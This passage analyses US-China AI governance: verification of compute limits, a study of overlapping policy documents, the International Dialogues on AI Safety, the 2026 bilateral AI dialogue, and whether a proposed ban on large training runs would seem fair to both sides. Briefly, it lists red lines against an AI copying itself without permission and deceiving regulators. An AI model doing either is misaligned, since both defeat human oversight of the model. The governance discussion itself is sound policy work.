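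In an agreement between states, a model's loss would be harder to check than compute. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but nobody outside a company can measure the loss of a secret model. If a developer publishes the version of a model from before reinforcement learning, anyone can test it, so Chinese developers who release such versions would be easier to check than American developers who do not.

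### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included government policies, company white papers and two Chinese scholars' draft laws. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line, marked 430 passages that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI, and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

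| Subject | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Transparency to users; reliability | Strong |
| Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together | Strong |
| Dangerous capabilities; cybersecurity; bias | Moderate |
| Testing; outside audits; licensing and registration | Moderate |
| Controls on data and compute | Weak |
| Privacy; liability; risk assessments | Weak |

Compute appears in two of these groups. Under licensing and registration, Siddiqui and colleagues compare the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations with the Chinese drafts, which would register models by capability or compute. They call the overlap moderate, though the American threshold was part of a binding order and the Chinese drafts had no official force. They find only weak overlap in controls on inputs, which they define as rules that restrict the sale, distribution or use of data and compute. That definition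 leaves out plans to build more compute, which make up most of what Chinese ministries write about it.

The study has dated quickly because much of its American evidence comes from Executive Order 14110, now revoked. The researchers also graded overlap by discussion instead of measuring how often independent readers agreed. They recommend compute thresholds and registration as topics for "Track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts. Unofficial talks seem about right for subjects on which the two governments have no shared policy.

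#### What Chinese scientists have signed

Experts had already begun such talks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio. At Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the participants urged governments to monitor large data centres and to register models above a certain capability. In Beijing in March 2024, they called for the immediate registration of models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". They also listed red lines that no AI should cross, such as copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators.

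At later meetings in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, participants called for research on verification and for red lines that states could check. The senior Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing statement accepted compute as a possible trigger for oversight, but they signed as individuals, and registering a large training run is a much smaller step than banning it.

When Chinese officials bring up limits on compute, they are usually objecting to American export controls. They have described AI risk in other terms. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of his September 2026 talks with Trump, Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The United States can share the aims of keeping AI under human control and preventing its misuse, but neither aim requires limiting compute.

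### What the governments discussed in 2026

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The 2026 talks began on the economic track. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York on 20 September, where the two sides discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the Chinese side called the exchanges on economic and trade issues candid and constructive. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

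The visit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the next round in November, while the White House wanted it by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wording, which is almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the two presidents agreed to discuss the systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

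Neither text on the dialogue mentions compute, chips or training thresholds. Officials may have raised them in private, but nothing they published commits either side to discuss them. A channel for incidents needs an idea of what counts as an incident and someone to answer the call, but no common unit of compute or inspectors. BIS's new rule on Chinese customers of foreign data centres took effect less than eight weeks after the visit.

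Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The September channel resembles such a first step. States have often begun arms control this way. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. But a hotline can also exist for decades without leading to limits.

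### Limits both sides would accept as fair

The proposed ban would apply equally to American and Chinese training runs, but American companies would start ahead. They have already trained models far above 10^24 operations and could keep selling access to them, with about seven times as much compute as China to run them on. China could object that the treaty would keep it behind the United States.

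The United States would also give up its lead, Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because American companies could no longer extend it under their plan. They argue that this lead is small. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor would need a couple of years if the two countries stopped together without binding anyone else.

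The treaty fits China's aim of building more compute better than might be expected. It restricts how countries train models but does not cap how much compute they own, so China could still build 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 and use it for hospitals, factories and schools. Scher and colleagues also offer participating states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which is close to what Beijing demands for poorer countries. Their export controls apply mainly to states outside the agreement.

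The proposed limit of 10^24 operations conflicts directly with Chinese plans. MIIT's 2025 plan supports training models of up to ten trillion parameters. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^26 operations, 900 times the limit. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but even a model using one in twenty would need 45 times the limit. A cap near 10^26 would conflict much less with Chinese plans and be easier to check, but Scher and colleagues would regard it as far too high.

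Other countries would also have reason to complain. The draft gives control of the agreement to an Executive Council that would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add more. The council is meant to stay small so that it can act quickly. The government of Brazil or Indonesia, which has just joined a Chinese-led organisation that promised it an equal say, might see the council as two rich countries deciding how much compute everyone else may use.

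Sanctions that work against a small state would do little against a member of the council. If the United States or China broke the ban, the other's most effective response would be to resume its own training. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and they acknowledge that this shortens the warning time. A country with 100,000 H100-class chips in one place could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days.
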